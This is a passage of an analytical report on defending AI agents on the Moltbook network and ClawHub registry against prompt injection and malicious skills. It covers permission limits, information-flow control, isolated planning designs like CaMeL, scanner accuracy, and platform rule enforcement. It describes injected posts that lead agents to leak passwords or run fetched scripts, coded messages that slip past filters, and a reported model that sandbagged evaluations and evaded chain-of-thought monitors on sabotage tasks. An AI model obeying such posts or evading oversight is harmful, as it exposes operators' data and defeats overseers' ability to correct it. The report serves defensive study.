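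This definition covers only which routes exist. Deciding what the gate should let through is a separate problem, as Rushby says of his encryption device. If the gate passes ordinary text, a person or a program has to judge the text's purpose and effect, which is still difficult, but this happens at one point the group controls instead of at every agent. The gate can largely avoid this by accepting only fixed forms, such as a version number or a name from an approved list. The forty agents could then learn that version 2.1 of a calendar skill is unsafe, but they couldn't read the Android guide.

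## The case for limiting what each agent may do

People who favour permission limits expect some posts to be hostile and let them through anyway. They restrict what the agent can do next.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do at its user's request, it can also do by mistake or because of a prompt injection. An operator who accepts this doesn't have to estimate how likely a post is to fool the model. They can instead consider what a stranger could do with the tools they have given the agent.

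### Least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. An agent that collects Moltbook posts about calendars needs to fetch pages from one site and write to one file. It doesn't need the operator's passwords, and if it can't reach them, no post can make it reveal them. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes nono, a tool that enforces such limits through the core of the operating system. It blocks access to sensitive files and keeps passwords out of the agent's memory, and the model can't override it. OpenClaw can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, a restricted environment on the same machine, but the operator has to switch this on.

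Some agents need dangerous access to do their job, though. An email assistant has to read the inbox and send mail, and these permissions are reasonable separately but dangerous together. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected prompt can still send out sensitive data in a plausible email.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the combination that allows data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker who gets text in front of an agent with all three can make it fetch the data and send it to him. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but that can be hard, since even a tool that only loads images can send data out. A single tool can also supply all three, as did a GitHub connector that could read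 issues filed by strangers, access private code and publish proposed changes. Willison distrusts filters that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, because there are endless ways to phrase a malicious instruction and 95 percent is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

An OpenClaw agent on Moltbook can easily end up with the full trifecta, because it can open files on its operator's computer, read strangers' posts, and send data out by posting. The trifecta describes only data theft, but a post can also get an agent to delete files or install malware.

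Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers those cases too. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

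An operator could apply the rule to Moltbook in several ways. He could let the agent read and post freely from a machine with no private data on it (A and C). He could let it read both posts and his files, but require approval before it posts or runs a command (A and B). Or he could let it act on his accounts, but show it only posts from authors he trusts (B and C). Meta adds that an agent can sometimes switch from one pair to another during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

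The rule treats a new session as a fresh start, which doesn't suit OpenClaw well. Its heartbeat normally shares a session with the operator's private conversation, and even a new session inherits the agent's long-term memory, which may contain claims from strangers' posts. The operator would have to treat the memory file as untrusted input or give the Moltbook agent a separate memory.

### Information-flow control

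Under the Rule of Two, the operator mostly sets an agent's access in advance. Information-flow control changes that access as the agent reads, so an agent might be allowed to use a password until it opens a stranger's post. The software applies this limit without checking whether the post is malicious. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, explains that such defences focus on what a text may influence, because harm can come from influence as well as from content.

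Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how this works. Software outside the model gives every input a trust label. In the simplest version a label is either trusted, written here as 1, or untrusted, written as 0. If the context window holds inputs with labels t₁ to tₙ, the label of the whole context is

t = min(t₁, …, tₙ)

and the software carries out an action a only if

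t ≥ r(a),

where r(a) is the trust level that the action requires. A single untrusted input makes the whole context untrusted. This is deliberately cautious. The software can't tell which parts of the context shaped the model's output, so it assumes that all of them did.

Suppose an operator asks his agent what others on Moltbook use to manage their calendars. His request is trusted, so t is 1. The agent then opens a post recommending a calendar skill. The post is untrusted, so t drops to 0. The agent may still summarise the post for the operator, which requires only 0, but the software blocks it from installing the skill or using the operator's calendar password, which both require 1. The software doesn't rely on the model's judgement, so it blocks these actions even if the post leads the model to attempt them. It would also block the installation if the skill were excellent. If the operator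 had named the skill in his request, the agent could have installed it before opening Moltbook.

A second label covers confidentiality by listing who may read a piece of data. When an agent combines several sources, only people who could read all of them may read the result. In an example from Microsoft, an agent is answering Alex's email. Alex has a message from Priya with a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and another from Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures yet. Priya's message may be read by Alex and Priya, and Marco's by Alex and Marco. Only Alex is on both lists, so the agent can't reply to Marco on its own after reading both messages. This stops the agent from leaking the figures even though nobody has attacked it.

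These guarantees are weaker than noninterference because Costa and colleagues track data as it moves, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. For example, an agent could reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question through its choice between two tools. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive to be practical. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that leaks through such choices can be made efficient.

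The labels also have to be right. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and leaves out attacks hidden in a tool's description. This assumption is hard to apply to Moltbook's instruction file. If the operator labels the file trusted, whoever controls Moltbook's server can direct the agent. If the operator labels it untrusted, the agent can't take any action that requires trust after reading the file, which it does on every visit.

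### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

With one shared context, a single visit to Moltbook would restrict an agent for the rest of the session. Several designs avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions.

The main example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two models, according to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). The planning model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the quarantined model's answers as variables. The planning model can refer to these variables by name without seeing their contents.

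Nikolaou and colleagues describe a program that reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. A malicious message in the channel can't add a step, because the planning model has already written the program. But it could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks the tags before it uses a tool. For instance, it could block any email to an address that came from an untrusted message.

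For the calendar question, the program would fetch the posts, have the quarantined model summarise them and show the operator the result. The program has no step that installs anything, so no post could get a skill installed.

FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, is more flexible. Its planning model can open a variable when it needs to, but the context then becomes untrusted. It can also query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to a fixed set, such as yes or no. An operator might let a yes-or-no answer influence a restricted action, since an attacker could control only one bit. The question still has to be chosen carefully, because if it is "Is this skill safe to install?", a false yes could be enough to get a malicious skill installed.

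CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a forbidden step near the end can waste all the work before it. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before the first step runs and, if it finds a violation, has the planning model rewrite the program. That would help an agent working overnight, which could otherwise stop halfway through a job. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

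### How well the designs work

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel settings. They count how many tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks there with comparable task performance, but Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in completed tasks at up to 30 percent for designs of this type, including CaMeL.

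In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of performance with and without CaMeL. They tested teams in which one agent delegates work to others. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. Better models seem to write better programs, so the loss may keep shrinking.

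For attacks, they divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents and made 949 attempts on each model in each configuration. The results, averaged over the five models, were:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Only the models' own resistance | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL, which also separates instructions from data when agents delegate | 0.0% |

The averages combine very different results for different models. Without CaMeL, 36.1 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may not be immune, since stronger attacks tailored to it might work. Multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on the maintenance tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues haven't extended it to networks of equals, such as Moltbook.

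CaMeL did much worse on tasks in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which tested several defences on newly written attack cases. It let through the fewest attacks, 2.5 percent against 17.5 percent with no defence, but completed only 27.5 percent of the tasks. PromptArmor, which screens inputs for injections instead of restricting actions, let through 7.5 percent of attacks and completed 90 percent of the tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests a set of about forty cases, so CaMeL's 2.5 percent may be a single attack.

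On those figures, many operators would choose the filter. The designers answer that testing against a fixed set of attacks makes filters look better than they are, because a real attacker can keep trying until something works. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which attackers who adapted to their target got past a combination of two trained defences every time, and past twelve other defences of this kind with similar ease. That seems a good reason to accept a lower completion rate for an agent that can spend money or delete files, though it matters less for one that only writes summaries.

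Developers can already try FIDES, which Microsoft (2026) added in May as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft also worked with GitHub on a version of GitHub's coding agent that tracks labels, and on a connector that labels issues from public projects as untrusted. The label-tracking agent doesn't yet cover all of GitHub's tools.

### When nobody is there to approve

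Many of these designs require a person's approval when the software can't permit an action on its own. The Rule of Two requires it when an agent needs all three properties, and Microsoft's software can allow an action, block it or request approval. For most of the day, no one is available to approve the actions of an agent that visits Moltbook every half hour. Meta acknowledges that approval can be disruptive or ineffective for background processes.

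Kolluri and colleagues measured how much agents depend on approval by counting the AgentDojo tasks that each design completed without human help. With o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3 percent. Simple labels raised this to 35.5 percent and FIDES to 50.1 percent. Their own design, Prudentia, reached 59.1 percent. It builds on FIDES but tells the planning model what the labels and rules are, so that the model can look for a plan that doesn't need approval. Labels make an agent less dependent on people, which is the designers' main reply to this objection. Even with Prudentia, about four in ten tasks went unfinished without a person, though newer models may do better.

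Prudentia did better still on a benchmark with a simulated copy of Reddit. Injected instructions diverted an ordinary agent in 36 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model. They never diverted Prudentia, and it never needed approval. This result may not carry over to Moltbook, where agents are supposed to read the posts they reply to. The benchmark's tasks were to upvote a post or comment on one, and the agent could do them without reading what strangers had written.

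An unattended agent could also save its requests until the operator is back. Installing a calendar skill, for example, can wait until morning. But one request per visit would add up to 48 a day, and people who see that many tend to approve them without looking. Prudentia reduces the number by letting a person approve a text instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the person gives one approval instead of ten, but that approval may cover a line they didn't notice.

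Meta is researching oversight agents that would give approval in place of a person. They would be available at all hours, but an attacker could try to fool them too if they read the same untrusted text as the agents they oversee.

### When labels pile up

Labels that only become stricter can eventually stop an agent from doing much. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. Every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another. An OpenClaw agent could reach that point quickly. Its first visit to Moltbook makes the session untrusted, so anything it then saves to memory is untrusted too. The next session becomes untrusted as soon as it loads that memory.

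One remedy is to hide text in variables, as CaMeL and FIDES do. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) proposes having a sub-agent read the text. The sub-agent keeps its tools but faces restrictions once it has read something untrusted. Costa and colleagues mention a method that identifies which messages influenced an answer and regenerates it from those alone, so that an unrelated post no longer affects the label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed material from a known author could get a more lenient label. In that case, a platform that checks signatures on skills would help operators set their permission limits.

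These remedies help when an agent only has to summarise untrusted text or pass it along, but they help much less when the agent is supposed to learn from it. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failed tasks to programs that the planning model had written before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result calls for one, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths its program already contains. Under these designs, an unattended agent could summarise the Android guide but couldn't carry out its instructions unless the operator had decided to trust the guide's author. This restriction is safer, but it makes the guide much less useful to an agent.

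### False and harmful text

A trust label records where a text came from, not whether it is true, so a false statement can pass every check. In the calendar example, the agent may tell its operator that the skill is widely used and safe because the post said so, and the operator may then install it himself. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless in their basic rules. They also describe a rule for sending messages that requires the choice of recipient to come from a trusted source but allows the message to draw on untrusted text. An agent that follows this rule can still send an attacker's claims to the intended recipient.

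A design that only stops posts from triggering actions would have let an agent repeat the false claims that Zhang and colleagues planted. Meta says the Rule of Two doesn't protect against misinformation or spam. Kolluri and colleagues likewise limit their guarantees to security and exclude a model's own errors.

An operator could also apply the checks to text, since Costa and colleagues allow for rules on answers to the user. For example, the operator could require a trusted context for posting on Moltbook. But then an agent that had read the feed directly couldn't reply to anything in it, and conversation would largely stop. A milder option is to show people where a claim came from, as Microsoft suggests for approval requests. Software could also pass this information to the next agent, and Microsoft's prototypes already send labels between programs. Programs that don't support the labels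 still work, but they ignore them.

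## Whether harmful content can be recognised when intent cannot be inspected

A platform that bans harmful posts has to recognise them, and so does the gate of an isolated group of agents if it lets ordinary text through. Neither can inspect an agent's intent, so both have to identify harmful content from the text.

### What 10a Labs found on Moltbook

The AI security company 10a Labs used a language model to sort 228,684 Moltbook posts by how harmful they looked (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). About 39,500 agents had published the posts between 28 January and 13 February.

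The model first separated benign posts from the rest. It then divided the rest into toxic posts (open harassment), manipulative posts (pressure such as false authority or urgency) and malicious posts (scams, malware, theft of passwords or keys, destructive commands). A post that fitted several categories went into the most serious one.

| Label | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 186,891 | 81.72% |
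| Toxic | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, with no further label | 513 | 0.22% |

The model labelled 18.28 percent of the posts harmful. Experts read about 400 posts from all four categories and revised the model's instructions to deal with ambiguous cases. They found the model reliable on benign, toxic and malicious posts, and disagreed with it most often about manipulative ones. A cybersecurity specialist reviewed the posts labelled malicious and confirmed that they showed signs of a technical threat. 10a Labs gives no error rates and cautions that the labels reflect "content risk rather than verified intent".

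The 18.28 percent figure is imprecise because seven in ten of the harmful posts carry the label that the experts trusted least. The 1.48 percent figure is more reliable, but it could be too low. The specialist saw only posts that the model had flagged, and 400 posts are too few to show how many malicious posts the model missed. If it had missed as many as it found, a sample of a hundred "benign" posts would contain only about two malicious ones. The malicious label also covers some posts that hardly fit its definition. For example, the second-largest cluster, about 5 percent of the malicious posts, was misinformation about the collapse of civilisation.

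Many of the malicious posts are dangerous regardless of who wrote them or why. One invited agents to help build a "hospital gateway" by running a command that fetched a script from an unnamed server and executed it. Another offered free access to a Claude model through an unknown server, which could then have read everything the agent sent. A third asked other agents for their secret keys. Posts like these appeared among ordinary discussions of trading and automation, so a platform can't remove them by closing a few bad communities.

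### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate filter makes a lot of mistakes when malicious posts are rare. Suppose a filter catches 95 percent of malicious posts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. Both rates are assumptions for the sake of illustration. Applied to the 10a Labs figures, they give:

- malicious posts caught: 0.95 × 3,378 ≈ 3,209
- malicious posts missed: 3,378 − 3,209 = 169
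- other posts flagged: 0.02 × 225,306 ≈ 4,506
- share of flags that are right: 3,209 ÷ (3,209 + 4,506) ≈ 42%

Some of the 4,506 would be toxic or manipulative posts that a platform might want to remove anyway. But for nine in ten flagged posts to be malicious, the filter could flag only about 0.16 percent of the other posts.

At a minute each, one human moderator could check the site's flags, about 450 a day, in a working day and restore the harmless posts. But agents reply so quickly that the site would have to hold flagged posts until the moderator had checked them.

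If nobody reviews the flags and the software deletes every post it flags, it removes more harmless posts than malicious ones. It would probably make most of its mistakes on setup guides and security warnings. If the software attaches a warning instead, an agent that heeds every warning loses the same harmless posts, and an agent that ignores the warnings gets no protection. About ten malicious posts a day still appear with no warning.

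A second filter would help if it made different mistakes. Suppose the platform removed only posts that two such filters both flagged. If their errors were independent, it would remove about 3,049 malicious posts and 90 others, and miss 329 malicious posts. But two language models trained on similar text probably misjudge many of the same posts, so the real gain would be smaller.

Recognising a post's topic is easier than deciding whether the post is malicious. According to ClawHub's *moltbook* page, which reproduces a version of Moltbook's skill, Moltbook's AI moderation scans every post and removes those about cryptocurrency, except in communities that allow them. That filter doesn't have to predict what a post will lead other agents to do. Mass posting campaigns are also easier to spot, because of their volume.

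### Why no scanner can be right about every program

A program does only what its instructions specify, but no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will do something harmful such as sending out saved passwords. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation and which applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

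No scanner can correctly determine, for every skill, whether it will steal passwords. A hypothetical calendar skill could search for an odd perfect number, which is an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, and send out the operator's passwords if it finds one. Mathematicians don't know whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether the skill would ever steal anything. A scanner that was always right about theft would settle the mathematical question. Any other calculation could replace the search, so the scanner could also be used to determine, for every calculation, whether it will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

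The theorem is less of a problem for registries than it sounds, because it rules out a scanner that never accepts a harmful skill and never rejects a harmless one, but a registry can choose to err on the side of refusal. It could reject this skill for containing code that sends out passwords, whether or not that code would ever run. It can also accept only skills written in a restricted form that software can check. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that the theorem strictly concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, but that working out what a program does remains hard on real computers, especially when its author is trying to avoid detection.

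### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub initially had no automated scanning, according to the survey *SoK* (2026). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. An early audit of 2,857 skills found 341 malicious ones, and *SkillSieve* (2026) reports that 335 belonged to one campaign, ClawHavoc. By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills, which stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, to twelve accounts. One account had published 677 of them, and nothing had distinguished the twelve accounts from those of honest newcomers in advance.

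Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe the defences that ClawHub had in place by the end of May. It uses three kinds of scanner:

- VirusTotal checks files with about seventy antivirus engines.
- A set of fixed rules looks for dangerous patterns in code and text.
- NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model to assess a skill's instructions and the powers it asks for.

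Another language model classifies each skill using the results and information about where the skill came from. Of 67,453 skills, it classified 206 (0.3 percent) as malicious and 37.8 percent as suspicious.

The scanners seldom agree. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69 percent of cases, and 81.9 percent of the flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner. This is partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 72.8 percent of the skills with a malicious verdict, while SkillSpector flagged only 6.8 percent of them but 75.3 percent of those with a suspicious verdict. The scanners disagree even about the Moltbook skill, which VirusTotal rated suspicious and OpenClaw's own scan rated benign with high confidence.

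Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, warn that the verdicts are automated and haven't been confirmed by people. "Suspicious" means someone should review the skill before trusting it. One skill marked suspicious, a television remote control from a known OpenClaw maintainer, could also take commands through Telegram and didn't properly disclose this. An agent with nobody to ask must either refuse more than a third of the registry or install skills despite the warning.

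### How accurate the scanners are

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The table shows three of them: ClawHub's own rules, the most accurate scanner that any registry uses, and the most accurate overall, which no registry uses. The last two used a language model, Qwen3.6.

| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
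|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| skill-scanner | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter | 7.0% | 6.3% |

ClawHub's rules are only one layer of its defences, so the registry as a whole should catch more than the rules alone do. Fixed rules do badly partly because a malicious skill may contain no malicious code. One skill for analysing lost bitcoin included instructions to download and run a program, or to copy a script from a web page into the terminal. A language model can interpret such instructions but may still let them through. In more than half of skill-vetter's misses, it identified the harmful instructions but dismissed them because the package contained no code to carry them out.

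The base-rate problem is worse for skills than for posts. If skill-vetter's error rates held across ClawHub, and the registry's count of 206 malicious skills was about right, skill-vetter would catch roughly 192 of them and wrongly flag about 4,200 other skills, so only about 4 percent of its flags would be correct.

The catch rate may also be lower for unfamiliar attacks. On a benchmark that Yang and colleagues hadn't used in the main test, skill-vetter with the same language model missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills. With better instructions and GPT-5.4 instead, it still missed about 32. Attackers have defeated many published filters by studying them and adapting.

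Uncertainty about intent also affects how researchers measure accuracy. Yang and colleagues rechecked 350 skills from public registries that earlier researchers had labelled malicious. These included all 157 skills identified in an audit of 98,380, and Yang and colleagues upheld 95 of those labels. Overall, they judged 243 skills malicious and 53 benign. They left the other 54 out of the test because they couldn't tell what the skill was for, or because its purpose was legitimate but it could still do harm. The accuracy figures therefore exclude the cases where knowing the author's intent would help most.

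### Harmless pieces that do harm together

A filter that judges each message separately can miss harm that comes from combining messages. Suppose one Moltbook post advises agents to keep their operators' passwords in a file called notes.txt so they don't lose them between sessions. Another post recommends a skill that publishes notes.txt so that other agents can learn from it. Either post could be well meant, but an agent that follows both will publish its operator's passwords.

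Glukhov and colleagues describe this kind of harm as

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ)

where w is something that a filter forbids, each e is a piece that it permits, and S is the way the pieces fit together. A filter that checks the pieces one at a time never sees S. They had chatbots in mind. A user can ask in separate conversations for a program that records keystrokes, a program that emails a file, and a message asking someone to open an attachment, and then combine them into spyware.

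The person doing this must already know S, and the pieces must be worth having. Someone who assembles a forbidden text from single letters learns nothing, because they needed the text to choose the letters. But on an agent network, the attacker can have the victim's agent assemble the pieces. Yang and colleagues cite three studies of attacks that split harmful behaviour across several skills, each of which passes a scanner. A platform could check everything an agent has read on its site, but not what that agent got from ClawHub or by email.

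Glukhov and colleagues also prove a stronger result about coded messages. Let P be the set of messages that a filter permits. Assume that the sender can apply any one-to-one code g, that the recipient may know how to reverse it, and that encoding a forbidden message doesn't make it acceptable, so if x is not in P, then g(x) is not in P either.

If a filter consistently forbids every message that could be an encoded version of a forbidden one, it must permit everything or nothing. Once it forbids any message x, it must also forbid every other message y, because some code turns x into y.

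For example, two agents might have agreed that "lovely weather in Lisbon" means "delete the logs", and the sentence alone would not reveal this. But the proof only rules out a filter that catches every coded message. A filter can still catch most attacks by strangers. Someone who wants to hijack an unfamiliar agent on Moltbook has no agreed code with it, so he has to write something the agent will understand or explain how to decode it, and a filter can look for both. Judging content is therefore much more promising against attacks by strangers than against agents working together.

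Glukhov and colleagues conclude that filtering should be treated as a security problem. They favour controls on what a model can access, similar to permission limits. They also consider allowing only messages from an approved list, but cooperating agents can encode any message one bit at a time using just two permitted messages.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This is the closest thing to direct evidence of an agent's intent. For example, two agents could post the same recommendation for a malicious calendar skill, but their chains of thought might show that one had tried the skill and found it useful, while the other's operator had told it to hide what the skill does.

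Moltbook receives only the finished post, so it can't check the agent's chain of thought for evidence of intent. The operator may be able to read the chain of thought if the agent's software records it, and so may the model's developer if the model runs on the developer's servers. A platform could require agents to submit their reasoning with each post, but it couldn't check that the operator's software had sent the agent's actual reasoning.

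Developers use this evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its model GPT-6 Astra, describes monitoring the chains of thought of Astra and similar models inside the company. OpenAI also monitors for misaligned behaviour when customers use Astra with tools. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's claim that reading chains of thought has helped its researchers reduce such behaviour.

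But OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. In the model's safety card, quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

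Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do on request better than what it does in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the chain of thought, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. On an agent network, though, a dishonest operator could also tell Astra to evade monitoring.

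The evidence may become weaker still. Astra uses looped transformers, which run text through the same layers several times, so the model can do more of its work without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts expect other companies to take the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

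Even a completely honest chain of thought wouldn't reveal every harmful post, because an agent that passes on a false claim it believes has no intent to deceive.

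## Whether platforms can enforce rules on agents

A platform that can recognise a bad post still has to get agents to follow its rules. For this, Moltbook relies partly on its server and partly on the instruction files its agents fetch. It changed those files repeatedly in its first weeks, and Zerhoudi and colleagues used the changes to test which rules agents follow.

### Six changes to the instruction files

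The researchers, most of them at the University of Passau, collected 41 copies of Moltbook's files that the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had saved between 30 January and 5 March 2026. There were 27 copies of the skill file, 12 of the heartbeat checklist and 2 of a separate rules file. The researchers dated six changes by comparing each copy with the one before. They then compared activity on the site in the seven days before and after each change. For the last change, the period afterward was four days.

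| Date | Change | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | None visible |
| 5 February | Agents visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts that got a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%; median wait for the first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds |
| 8 February | On its first day, an agent may make 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | Average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
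| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the general community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Agents must solve a puzzle before a post becomes public; looser advice on following others | Posts per day rose by 160%; spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% of posts |
| About 1 March | New heartbeat checklist | Posts per day fell by 48% |

The new checklist had four steps instead of eight. Agents were to make replying to comments on their own posts their top priority, upvote anything they genuinely enjoyed, and not post just because time had passed.

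Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits changed behaviour immediately, while agents ignored advice until it became a step in their checklist. Moltbook's files had long included advice to upvote helpful posts, correct wrong ones and welcome newcomers, but few agents followed it. After upvoting became a checklist step, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent.

If they are right, control of that checklist gives Moltbook a power over its users that no social network for people has.

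### What a before-and-after comparison can show

A sharp shift on the day of a change is some evidence that the change caused it, and six changes are better evidence than one. But all the agents got the new file at about the same time, so the researchers had no group without the file for comparison. Something else that happened that week could also explain the shift.

The first four changes came so close together that the seven-day windows around them overlap. The set of active agents also kept changing. Of the 53,809 agents that had acted at least five times, 92.7 percent were last active more than two days before the data end, so comparing two weeks partly means comparing different agents.

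After the cryptocurrency rule, daily cryptocurrency posts in the general community fell from 24,055 to 4,167, but their share of all posts there only fell from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. These figures imply that total posts there fell by about 80 percent, from roughly 59,400 a day to 11,700. If the cryptocurrency share hadn't changed, cryptocurrency posts would still have dropped to about 4,700 a day, so the smaller share accounts for only about 560 of the nearly 20,000 daily cryptocurrency posts that disappeared. Most of the fall probably came from the end of a surge on 11 and 12 February, when agents created as many as 148,897 posts in a day. The share came down to 15.1 percent by the week before 25 February, so the rule may have worked slowly, but the share jumped to 53.1 percent the following week.

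The limits on new agents raise a similar doubt. New agents averaged 3.8 posts and about 29 comments on their first day before 8 February, and 3.6 posts and 0.4 comments afterwards. A limit of 20 comments can't explain a drop to 0.4. Nearly three times as many agents joined in the later window, which included the February surge, and many of them were probably scripts that only posted. The average of 3.6 posts is above the limit of three, so either Moltbook let some agents exceed the limit, or the researchers' first day doesn't match the 24 hours that Moltbook counts.

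The puzzle may have worked better than Zerhoudi and colleagues think. They judge it a failure because spam and cryptocurrency posts increased after 25 February. But a post was supposed to stay hidden until its agent had solved the puzzle, and the share of posts still waiting rose from 28.7 to 66.8 percent. Verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, while total posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629. If the waiting posts were hidden, most of the extra posts never reached other agents. Judging the puzzle therefore requires knowing how much of the spam was in verified posts.

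The March checklist is the main evidence that agents ignore advice until it becomes a step, but the results are mixed. Upvotes on comments rose by 0.4 percentage points, while the share of threads in which the original author took part fell from 13.1 to 12.7 percent, even though replying was now the top priority. Zerhoudi and colleagues think this change needed more time, which seems doubtful because an agent on the recommended schedule would have gone through the new checklist almost 200 times in four days. The researchers split their data at 5 March, when the archive captured the new checklist, but the new version may already have been in place on some of the days before.

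They attribute the 48 percent fall in posts to the line about not posting for the sake of it, which they count as a hard limit. But that line and the cryptocurrency rule are both advice, and neither binds an agent the way a server limit does. Moltbook could measure the effect of such lines properly by giving a new checklist to a random half of its agents, though the two halves would still read each other's posts, which would make the effect somewhat harder to detect.

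### Limits that don't bind everyone

A server limit doesn't depend on the agent's model, but someone has to build it and apply it to every account. Moltbook may not have done this with its comment limit. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that an influx of new agents hid the limit's effect, but their data include an account that had performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, and was still active in March. Unless most of those actions were posts, the server can't have been making this account wait 20 seconds between comments. On the busiest day in early February, agents left 2.2 million comments, which would take 22,000 agents commenting as often as the limit allowed.

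Spammers could also post in bulk. *When Agents Talk* describes two coordinated campaigns that published thousands of posts within minutes, peaking at about 5,000 in one minute. That is more than a third of the site's daily average in the same data. Even at three posts per new account, 5,000 posts would take fewer than 1,700 accounts.

Moltbook accounts were easy to get, as Wiz's average of 88 per person suggests. Zerhoudi and colleagues seem to contradict this, concluding that Moltbook had no bot farms because all but eight of the 106,916 X accounts they found linked to agents were linked to just one agent. But they could count only agents with a linked X account, and one person can open many X accounts. In their data, 98.8 percent of the linked accounts still had the default profile picture and the median number of followers was zero, which would fit accounts opened just to verify an agent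 but doesn't prove it. Moltbook's check established that an agent had a linked X account, but did not establish who ran the agent.

The test meant to keep people from posting as agents was also weak. 10a Labs notes that a person could solve it by hand or with a language model, then post through the site's programming interface. 10a Labs cites an analysis estimating that most active accounts may involve human influence.

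Moltbook could probably tolerate not knowing whether a human or an agent wrote a post, since a malicious post does the same damage either way. Not knowing how many accounts one person controls is a bigger problem. A platform without that information can still limit activity across the whole site, for example by quarantining new posts when thousands arrive in a minute.

### Whether agents police each other

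On a network for people, users do much of the enforcement by reporting, downvoting and arguing. Researchers disagree about whether agents do the same.

Zerhoudi and colleagues summarise a study by Manik and Wang (2026) of 39,026 Moltbook posts. Many of the posts urged readers to do something, but toxic replies were rare. Manik and Wang take this as a sign that agent communities regulate themselves, much as human communities do.

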